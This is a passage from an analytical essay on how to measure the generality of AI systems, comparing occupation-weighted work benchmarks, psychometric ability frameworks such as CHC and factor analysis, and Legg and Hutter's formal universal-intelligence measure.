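| A suite that is mostly programming | 80% | 10% | 10% | 78 | 55 |

Weighting occupations by employment puts System A well behind, and weighting them by total pay puts it ahead. On the programming suite, it looks like the more general system by a wide margin, although it is nearly useless for care work. Employment weights suit a claim about how many people's work a system can do, pay weights suit a claim about "economically valuable work", and equal weights suit a claim about how many kinds of job it can do.

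GDPval weights its occupations equally, even though it chose them by total pay. Concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year, count as much as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. The five real-estate occupations make up 11% of the score but only about 2% of the pay. They are included because real estate produces 13.8% of GDP, but much of that is rent on buildings.

The Remote Labor Index reports both the share of projects each model passed and the dollar value of those projects. In the first results, Grok 4 passed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but would have earned less ($858 against $1,180, out of a possible $143,991). Each model passed only four or five projects, so this is weak evidence about how the two compare.

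Pay is an awkward measure of importance. Care work is poorly paid partly because many people can do it, which doesn't make it easy for a machine. AI can also change the pay weights themselves. If System A made software almost free, developers' total pay would fall, and A's overall score would fall with it, although the system had not changed. Economists deal with the same problem in price indexes by fixing the basket of goods. Mazeika and colleagues take the same approach with "autoflation", which measures how much AI reduces the cost of a fixed set of 240 projects.

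In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose domains by share of GDP or from O\*NET, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks can't justify the price of the most expensive models. GDPx, their benchmark for the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, though they call the model bad at software engineering.

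Their reasoning is sound for a buyer deciding whether the best model is worth the money. For a claim of generality, it has the same flaw as dropping content writing from the Remote Labor Index, but in the opposite direction. The benchmark covers the domains where its makers expect advanced AI to matter most, so a high score is poor evidence about other domains.

### Physical and interpersonal work

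GDPval has no manual tasks, and neither it nor the Remote Labor Index includes much contact with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, customer service and team projects. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between individuals, extensive tacit knowledge or a company's own software. A perfect score on both would be weak evidence that a system could look after a patient, calm an angry customer or run a meeting.

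Including or excluding whole occupations can hide how much work a benchmark leaves out. Registered nurses passed GDPval's digital test, but the benchmark includes only the part of nursing that ends in a computer file. Weighting GDPval by pay would give nurses 11% of the total because they earn $323 billion in wages, though they might earn most of that at the bedside. Wang and colleagues handle this better by estimating the digital share of each occupation and multiplying its employment and pay by that share.

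If a claim is only about digital work, defenders of the work view can fairly reply that physical work needs a robot and that digital work is a large universe in its own right. That reply doesn't support a claim about most economically valuable work. It also doesn't explain why interpersonal work is missing, since much of it takes place by telephone, video or email, where a software system could take part. Benchmark makers leave it out mainly because it is hard to repeat and grade, and O\*NET at least makes the omission visible.

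### Jobs as bundles of separate tasks

Even a complete list of tasks can misrepresent a job. Both benchmarks give the system a clear request and the files it needs, then grade one set of outputs. At work, employees often have to find out what the task is, whom to ask and which of last year's spreadsheets is correct.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving less context by cutting the GDPval instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The average also counts every loss equally. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses rated roughly 3% of them as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

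Errors also accumulate when tasks depend on one another. If a job consists of ten linked steps and a system has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it completes the job without a mistake only 35% of the time. Real jobs are more forgiving because people check and correct their work, but a score on isolated tasks doesn't measure this checking and correction.

Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI systems with high scores to change jobs without replacing them, as coding agents have changed programming. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking. The Remote Labor Index partly avoids the objection because its projects were complete commissions, and freelancers usually work with little background information. But these are the projects that companies found easiest to hand to a stranger, so they are a biased sample of work.

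Another response is to make the tasks messier. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law using folders that contain irrelevant files. The best score was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but on a revised version of the test. An AI grader marks the answers against a rubric. Mercor used models to make the tasks harder, so the mix of tasks may differ from that of ordinary work.

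Epoch AI tested systems on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the system has to gather the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two that led Epoch's capabilities index. The tasks come from a single research organisation, but the result is direct evidence that a system can lead a capabilities index without being able to do a job to an employer's standard.

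Task length is no substitute for realism either. On the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rate was no lower on projects that had taken people longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons like those the evaluator METR reports for software tasks.

### Unpaid work and future work

People also cook for their families, raise children, help friends with their tax returns and write software for pleasure. Nobody pays for these tasks, so they have no weight in a wage-based universe, although an assistant that couldn't help with any of them would seem less general. A tester could add some of them from time-use surveys, which record how many hours people spend on activities such as childcare and housework, and weight them by those hours. But paid and unpaid work would then need a common unit, and if the tester used hours for both, the weights would no longer reflect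 economic value.

Catalogues of jobs are also always somewhat out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported shifting demand for freelance services and new combinations of skills. O\*NET's maintainers can add occupations, but scores from before and after an update then refer to different universes. New kinds of work may first appear in the catch-all categories, which are the hardest to test. Penetration testers, who break into computer systems to find weaknesses, come under "Computer Occupations, All Other". GDPval excluded all 70 categories with "All Other" in their names.

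Mazeika and colleagues have a more ambitious reply. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it couldn't do their next jobs because it had no general cognitive skills. A system that could do all current remote work without *overfitting* (learning the tested tasks too specifically) would probably have such skills, and could learn new jobs as they appeared. The argument depends on the system doing all of this work and doing it without overfitting. A score of 15.8% falls far short of the first condition, and testing the second requires kinds of work that the developers had no chance to train on. The argument also treats the tasks as evidence of underlying abilities, which a tester who accepts it could try to measure directly.

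## The ability view: measuring abilities instead of sampling tasks

An optician uses a letter chart to measure how sharp a customer's vision is. From that, the optician can predict whether the customer can read a road sign, without testing everything they might want to look at. The ability view treats intellectual work the same way. The tasks people might want done are endless, but they draw on a limited number of abilities, such as remembering, reading and reasoning. A tester who wants to know how general a system is should therefore cover the abilities, using whichever tasks measure them best.

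Psychologists have long tested people this way. According to *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence*, even the early Binet–Simon scale treated intelligence as a set of developing functions. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, such a test relies on construct validity. The tester needs evidence that the ability exists and that the items measure it, but the items don't have to resemble the work that the claim covers.

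### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll taxonomy

Psychologists found most of the abilities on their lists through *factor analysis*, which explains the correlations among many tests by a smaller number of underlying dimensions, called factors. A test's *loading* is its correlation with a factor. If two tests have only one factor in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings on that factor. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.56. If they correlate more strongly than that, they probably share a second, narrower ability.

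The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory organises a century of such results into three levels. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory and visual processing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen in one standard version. The bottom level has more than eighty narrow abilities, such as induction and the speed of scanning a picture.

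### An AGI score from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this taxonomy into a scoring system. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop the CHC theory. The paper keeps the mental abilities, leaves out physical ones such as touch and motor skill, and groups the rest into ten domains worth ten points each. A score of 100% means AGI.

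| Domain (10 points each) | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, inferring unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
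| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, simple arithmetic, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

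These scores date from October 2025, and the best systems are now much more capable than GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 figures. Anyone can produce a new score, because the definition specifies kinds of task and leaves assessors to find questions or use the best tests available. That makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but two assessors could give the same system different scores.

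Equal weights make the total hard to interpret. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that scored 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still get nine points for speed. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could count as generally intelligent, yet a system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to learn would score 90%. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the domain scores together, as a geometric mean does, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, and the total would not show the progress between them.

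The threshold is more robust than the percentage because a system reaches 100% only with full marks in every domain, whatever the weights. But the threshold still depends on which domains are included. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory, but its generality score gives half the weight to sensory and motor abilities. A system with perfect reasoning and no body could therefore score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and 50% on the LAPITHS scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their domains from a theory they can't revise to suit a verdict, but notes that they still had discretion over the weights, the way to combine them and the conditions for testing memory.

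The conditions for testing memory could change a system's score by up to ten points. A system that writes notes to a file and reads them the next day might earn some of the points that GPT-5 lost. Reynolds sees external retrieval as a way to fake persistence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, takes the opposite view and compares a test that bans tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. If a claim covers a system together with its tools, Krakauer's approach fits better.

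Covering abilities also doesn't remove the need to sample tasks. To score common sense, an assessor has to choose some questions, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. In the electric-circuit study, students' results varied widely between almost identical boxes, which shows how much the choice of tasks can matter even for a very narrow skill. An assessor who asks three questions about each narrow ability may cover the whole taxonomy and still measure most of it badly.

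### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill tests measure the wrong thing, because a developer can train a system to be skilled at almost any task, given enough data. Suppose two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000. They would score the same on a chess test, but the first is better at learning chess. Chollet's formula weights the skill a system reaches on each task by how much the task differs from anything the system has met, then divides by the system's built-in knowledge plus its experience.

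Chollet's formula produces a single number by taking a weighted average over a declared scope of tasks. The measure changes what a tester records about each task, but someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights.

His test, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is meant to have its own rule and to need only basic ideas such as counting, objects and symmetry, so practice on one should help little with another. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with interactive environments.

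GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, with the adapter that preserved its reasoning state, is strong evidence that a system can now learn unfamiliar environments of this kind. The score doesn't measure Chollet's ratio, because the ratio has experience in its denominator and people outside OpenAI don't know how much similar material the model trained on. The score also covers only one kind of learning. A system might master a small game in minutes and still struggle to learn how a particular law firm likes its contracts drafted.

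### Rating what each item demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to connect abilities with tasks. It puts item difficulty and system ability on the same scales, so that a tester can compare them directly.

Of the eighteen scales, eleven are for general capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and modelling other people's minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual an item is and how much work it involves, since these make items harder for other reasons. For example, ten easy sums that all have to be right are harder than one, but they don't need more mathematical ability. A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

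Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example items per level. A puzzle in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can solve an item at level 2, and one in ten thousand can solve an item at level 5. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) aims to replace this rule with estimates of the share of the world's population that would succeed.

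GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in twenty benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 items by hand, with three people per item, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good agreement.

The researchers then ran fifteen models on all the items. A model's *ability* on a scale is the level at which it has an even chance of success, estimated only from items on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and passed 62% of the items used for that estimate. Copying the hardest of those items 500 times would lower its pass rate to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because it would succeed just as often at each level.

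The profiles help explain results that look contradictory. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), 59.1% on science questions (GPQA) and 13.3% on olympiad problems (OlymMATH Hard). Its makers or critics could use any of the three as a test of "reasoning". The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were all between 4.2 and 4.5, far above the level GSM8K requires and close to the level OlymMATH Hard requires. GPQA requires less reasoning than some of the olympiad problems, but it also requires scientific knowledge.

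The ratings also show that benchmarks match their labels only loosely. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions differed most in how much they required searching through information and paying attention to it. By the researchers' tests, none of the twenty benchmarks both covered the abilities it claimed to measure and excluded others.

### Predicting results on unfamiliar tasks

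If abilities explain performance, they should predict it on tasks the system hasn't attempted. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program, an *assessor*, to predict from an item's nineteen ratings whether the model would pass it. They report AUROC, the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability of success to an item the model passes than to one it fails. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

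The average was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks entirely new to the assessor, and 0.75 on benchmarks entirely new to it. The probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average error of about 0.04 on the new benchmarks.

The researchers also trained a language model to read the questions and predict the results. It did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks and much further on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ratings therefore had only a small advantage on new tasks, but training each assessor on them took about four seconds, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

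In their preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that AUROC on new benchmarks fell by 0.01 to 0.06 for ordinary models and by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method is therefore weakest for the kind of model that now leads the field. The researchers blame a shortage of very hard items, since the best models still often succeeded at level 5.

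The "unfamiliar" tasks were also limited in kind, because all twenty benchmarks consist of written questions that can be graded automatically. The researchers excluded tasks that need long answers and discarded items on which two AI graders disagreed. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The results are good evidence that the scales carry over from one set of questions to another, but they aren't evidence about a seven-hour office project, in which a system has to find files, use software and correct its own mistakes.

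Eighteen scales with six levels each allow about a hundred trillion combinations of demands, so a short list of abilities can still define a large universe. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their 63 tasks leave much of it uncovered. But they found that six of the dimensions gave predictions almost as good as all nineteen, which supports the idea that a few abilities account for most of the differences between items, at least in this collection.

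### When an ability estimate doesn't depend on the items

Item response theory contains an older version of the claim that ability can be separated from the choice of questions. It often uses the same curve that Epoch AI fits to benchmark scores, but applies it to single items. The chance that a system passes an item depends on the system's ability, written θ, and on the item's difficulty and slope. If every item has a slope of 1, a system with an ability of 1 will pass 73% of items with difficulty 0 and 27% of items with difficulty 2. Fitting the curve to either score gives an ability of 1. Psychometricians call this property *invariance*. If it held for AI systems, a tester could use almost any set of items to measure how general a system is.

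It holds only under certain conditions:

- All the items measure the same ability, or the model includes a separate θ for each ability they measure.
- Once the system's ability is taken into account, passing one item doesn't affect the chance of passing another. Ten questions about one passage usually break this condition.
- The curve has the right shape, and each item has the same difficulty and slope for every system. A leaked item breaks this condition, because it is easier for systems that trained on it than for equally able systems that didn't.
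- The items are on a common scale, which testers arrange by giving some of the same items to different groups, or different items to the same group.

Even then, two estimates from different items will differ by chance, especially if the items are far too easy or too hard for the system.

The first condition causes the most trouble for claims of generality. Suppose a system has an ability of 1 at fixing bugs and −1 at reviewing contracts, and every item has difficulty 0. A test of only bugs gives an ability of 1, a test of only contracts gives −1, and an even mixture gives 0, so the estimated ability again depends on the choice of tasks. In a G study, the same problem would appear as a large system-by-family interaction.

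Zhou and colleagues also object that testers normally estimate an item's difficulty from the results of the systems that took it, so the estimates change as new systems arrive every few months. Testers also can't use the theory to predict results on an item that no system has tried. Zhou and colleagues' own ratings avoid both problems because the rubric sets an item's level before any system attempts it. But their ability scores are independent of the chosen items only if different items at the same level are equally hard. Making copies of the same items can't show that, so results on new benchmarks are the better test.

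### One general factor

The first condition would be simpler to satisfy if a single ability lay behind everything. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. If every test reflects the same general factor, it hardly matters which tests a tester uses, as long as there are enough of them. Spearman later called this "the indifference of the indicator". In people, the general factors from test batteries that different researchers built independently correlate at more than 0.95, according to studies that Krakauer cites.

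Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They downloaded results for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They used twelve tests chosen to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. Every correlation between the tests was positive, averaging 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 40–50% in people.

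This result supports a general factor better than it supports the CHC categories. The planned model, with four abilities under the general one, produced impossible estimates (negative variances). Ilić and Gignac replaced it with a model that had a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The new model fitted well only after they let some pairs of similar tests correlate beyond what the factors explained.

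The battery of twelve tests was also narrow. Nine came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. No test involved images, memory span or speed. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrowness may have inflated the factor, and they call it "artificial general ability", leaving open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement.

Later studies with other benchmarks have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), whose battery includes economic benchmarks, found that 79.4% of the variance was captured by the first *principal component*, the weighted combination of scores that captures as much variance as possible.

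The percentages aren't directly comparable. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, a factor model sets aside the noise specific to each benchmark, while a principal component can absorb it. For n tests with an average correlation of r, the first component takes up at least

[1 + (n − 1) × r] / n

of the variance. Ilić and Gignac's own correlations would therefore give at least 75% by this method instead of 65.6%. Four tests with no correlation at all would still give 25%.

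A strong general factor could support or weaken a claim of generality. It could mean that systems which do well on these tests will do well on most others. The neuropsychological study instead concludes from its own 75% figure that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. Correlations among the chosen tests can't settle this, because the disagreement is about tests outside the set.

The factor also describes only the differences between systems. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every system scored zero, the test would have no variance, so it couldn't correlate with other tests and a factor analysis would have to exclude it. The remaining tests could have a perfect general factor even though all the systems lacked an ability that any adult has. A general factor is therefore better evidence for ranking systems by generality than for calling any of them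 general.

### Krakauer's falling first component

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether AI's general factor is stable over time. The study covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025, 22 of which have scores on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), and HumanEval (programming). Krakauer calculated the first principal component separately for four periods.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance in the first component |
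|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began when reasoning models such as o1 arrived. Krakauer attributes the change to developers specialising after they had all been training larger models on more data. If so, a ranking on one set of tests would now predict rankings on other tests less well than it did in 2023.

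The fall from 92% to 64% is weak evidence for this. The 64% figure comes from four models, and a single correlation of 0.43 among four models has a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer says that a second factor can't be confirmed with so little data. In the pooled analysis, which adds models in order of release, the first component stays above 90%. That figure is inflated because newer models tend to be better at everything, and removing the trend over time lowers it from 93% to 81%.

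There is better evidence for a smaller fall. On five benchmarks, including GPQA, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Part of this fall may come from scores bunching near the maximum on the easier tests, which lowers correlations by narrowing the spread of scores. Even 77% is a larger share than *g* usually accounts for in people.

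Krakauer also subtracted the first component, found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, and took this to mean that models improve at one kind of task at the expense of another. But the average would be nearly the same without any trade-off. All five benchmarks count almost equally in the component, so each model's five remaining scores add up to about zero, and five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. MATH and GPQA were still positively correlated, as were GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills.

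### Thomson's bonds

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear when there is no general ability. Suppose that the mind consists of 1,000 small, independent elements, which Thomson later called bonds, and that each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will have about 250 elements in common. If a person's score is the sum of the elements the test uses, the correlation between two tests is

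r = √(p₁ × p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of elements that the two tests use. Here it is 0.5. Since this is a product of one number for each test, √p₁ and √p₂, the correlations look exactly as they would if a single factor lay behind all the tests, with those numbers as the loadings. A factor analysis would find a clear general factor, although no element has any influence on the others. To reproduce Ilić and Gignac's average of 0.73, each test would have to draw on about 73% of the elements.

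In language models, the overlap has some obvious possible causes. Developers train the models on much the same internet text, and many benchmarks require the same skills, such as understanding an English question and following a format. Krakauer treats shared training data and a shared way of processing information as rival explanations, and concludes that the evidence for the second is mixed.

If the tests correlate because of one underlying ability, a tester can measure that ability with any tasks and use the score to predict results on untested ones. If they correlate because they share elements, a score predicts results only on tasks that use the same pool of elements. For example, remembering a customer's complaint from last month might use elements that none of the tests used.

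Defenders of the general factor can reply that Thomson's theory also favours broad test batteries. By the same formula, a battery that uses 90% of the elements correlates at 0.95 with a score based on all of them, so it ranks systems almost as well as a general ability would. But this assumes that the battery covers most of the pool, and the factor analysis can't show whether it does.

### Whether human categories fit machines

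The CHC theory summarises differences between people, and some of its usefulness depends on how people's abilities correlate. A person who can repeat a long string of digits tends to reason well, so a psychologist can learn something about reasoning from a memory test. A computer program can repeat a million digits without being able to reason. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues argue that categories such as working memory and processing speed aren't very informative about AI. The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model also supports this view, though they note that reading and knowledge are hard to separate in people too, and that their tests of fluid reasoning were not very good.

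Hendrycks and colleagues use people as the standard of comparison, so a system that matches an educated adult in all ten domains meets their definition, however its own abilities are organised. They also test narrow abilities so that a strength in one can't hide a weakness in another. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't justify inferring performance on other tasks from performance in the ten domains. In people, correlations between abilities and later achievement support that inference. For machines, it needs separate evidence, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

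Zhou and colleagues count two capabilities as different if many conceivable tasks would need a high level of one but not the other, even if the two go together in people or in current models. This avoids copying human categories and lets a scale stay in the catalogue before systems differ much on it. They argue that reasoning scales might have seemed pointless for the models of 2023 but became informative when reasoning models appeared. The drawback is that the catalogue has no natural limit. It doesn't yet cover vision, navigation or tool use, and they expect to add scales as AI develops.

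## The formal view: every computable environment, weighted

The formal view includes every task a computer program could set, so its universe is already complete, whereas lists of occupations and abilities keep growing. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced a range of expert definitions to one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then combined performance across the widest range of environments they could define mathematically into a single score. Researchers still use this score as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, treats it as a continuous scale on which AGI and superintelligence need no exact thresholds.

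### The formula

An *environment* is a program that repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward and receives an action in return. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. Chess, mazes and a simulated office also fit this scheme.

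The universal intelligence of an agent is its average performance over all such environments, with a weight for each:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

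A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, from 1/1,024 at 10 bits to 1/2,048 at 11 bits. The weights add up to no more than 1, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it would learn simple patterns in many environments.

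### Why simple environments count for more

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter needed a rule for assigning unequal weights. They chose Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. If a question shows 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number, the examiner wants 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. If simple environments have more weight, an agent that looks for simple explanations will do better on average.

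*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Equal weights are possible in a finite universe, but they give every learner the same average score. Suppose a learner sees the colours of two apples, each red or green, and has to predict the colour of a third. The three apples can be coloured in eight ways. Whatever the learner predicts after seeing the first two, it is right in one of the two remaining cases and wrong in the other. Every prediction rule is therefore right in four of the eight cases.

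This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version in which every learner has the same expected error on unseen cases, (Y − 1)/Y, where Y is the number of possible answers. With ten possible answers, that error is 90%.

Unequal weights break the tie between learners. If the all-red and all-green sets each count three times as much as any other, a learner that expects the third apple to match the second is right 67% of the time, while one that expects the opposite is right 33% of the time. Anyone who says one system is a better general learner than another must therefore be giving some problems more weight, even if they don't say so.

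Some critics have argued that the No Free Lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which they don't use. They are right, but the theorem doesn't support their weights over any others. The better argument for favouring simple environments comes from real data. Equal weights would give almost all the weight to noise, because fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that such patternless data are extremely uncommon in practice. This is a good reason to favour environments with some structure, but not to halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description.

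### A universe that nobody picked by hand

Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid the cultural bias of choosing tasks and weights by hand by relying on computation. All the general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so the set of computable environments doesn't depend on any one culture or species.

The definition also provides a sampling frame, which most AI indexes lack. A tester can generate programs by flipping a coin for each bit, and short programs will come up more often, in proportion to their weights. The tester should then take a plain average of the scores, because weighting them again would count simplicity twice.

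The drawback is that almost nothing people care about has noticeable weight. If a particular simulation of a law office took 10,000 bits to describe, its weight would be 2^(−10,000), and a system that failed at it completely would lose nothing measurable from its score. Legg and Hutter suggest that even a human might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Defenders can reply that the score measures how well an agent learns in unfamiliar surroundings, as Chollet's ratio was meant to, and that a good learner could pick up legal work later. The claim about legal work is a prediction that would need testing in law offices.

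### Why nobody can compute the score

To find the complexity of an environment, a tester would have to find a program that computes it and rule out every shorter one. Some of those shorter programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and no general method can tell which are which. So a tester can't, in general, prove that a program is the shortest.

Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would allow a shorter description, but in practice they check for a limited number of patterns. A practical intelligence test would likewise run an agent in a sample of environments, which would introduce sampling error. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem of building such a test from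 the definition, which they called "not straightforward".

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a programming language had a one-word command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment in that language. The formula therefore needs a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that determines which programs count as short.

For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Adding a translator lets a program written for one machine run on another, so complexity on the two machines differs by no more than the translator's length. Ten extra bits are trivial when the string is a million bits long. But in the universal intelligence formula, complexity is an exponent, so ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

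A toy universe with three environments shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.9 | 0.3 | ½ (1 bit) | ¼ (2 bits) |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.6 | ¼ (2 bits) | ½ (1 bit) |
| Number puzzle | 0.2 | 0.6 | ¼ (2 bits) | ¼ (2 bits) |

A leads 0.55 to 0.45 on machine 1, but B leads 0.525 to 0.375 on machine 2. The agents are the same in both cases, and the machines differ by only one bit on the maze and one bit on the card game. A leads whenever the maze has more than 40% of the weight.

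Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if testers used only simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect has no limit without such a restriction.

Leike and Hutter's proof uses AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all environments with the formula's weights. By construction, no agent scores higher than AIXI if both AIXI and the test use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter then design a machine that gives nearly all the weight to one environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows some chosen policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy unless the future reward it expects from doing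 so is already close to zero, so it never learns whether deviating would really end its rewards. If the policy is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, this AIXI does worse than random guessing.

An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine.

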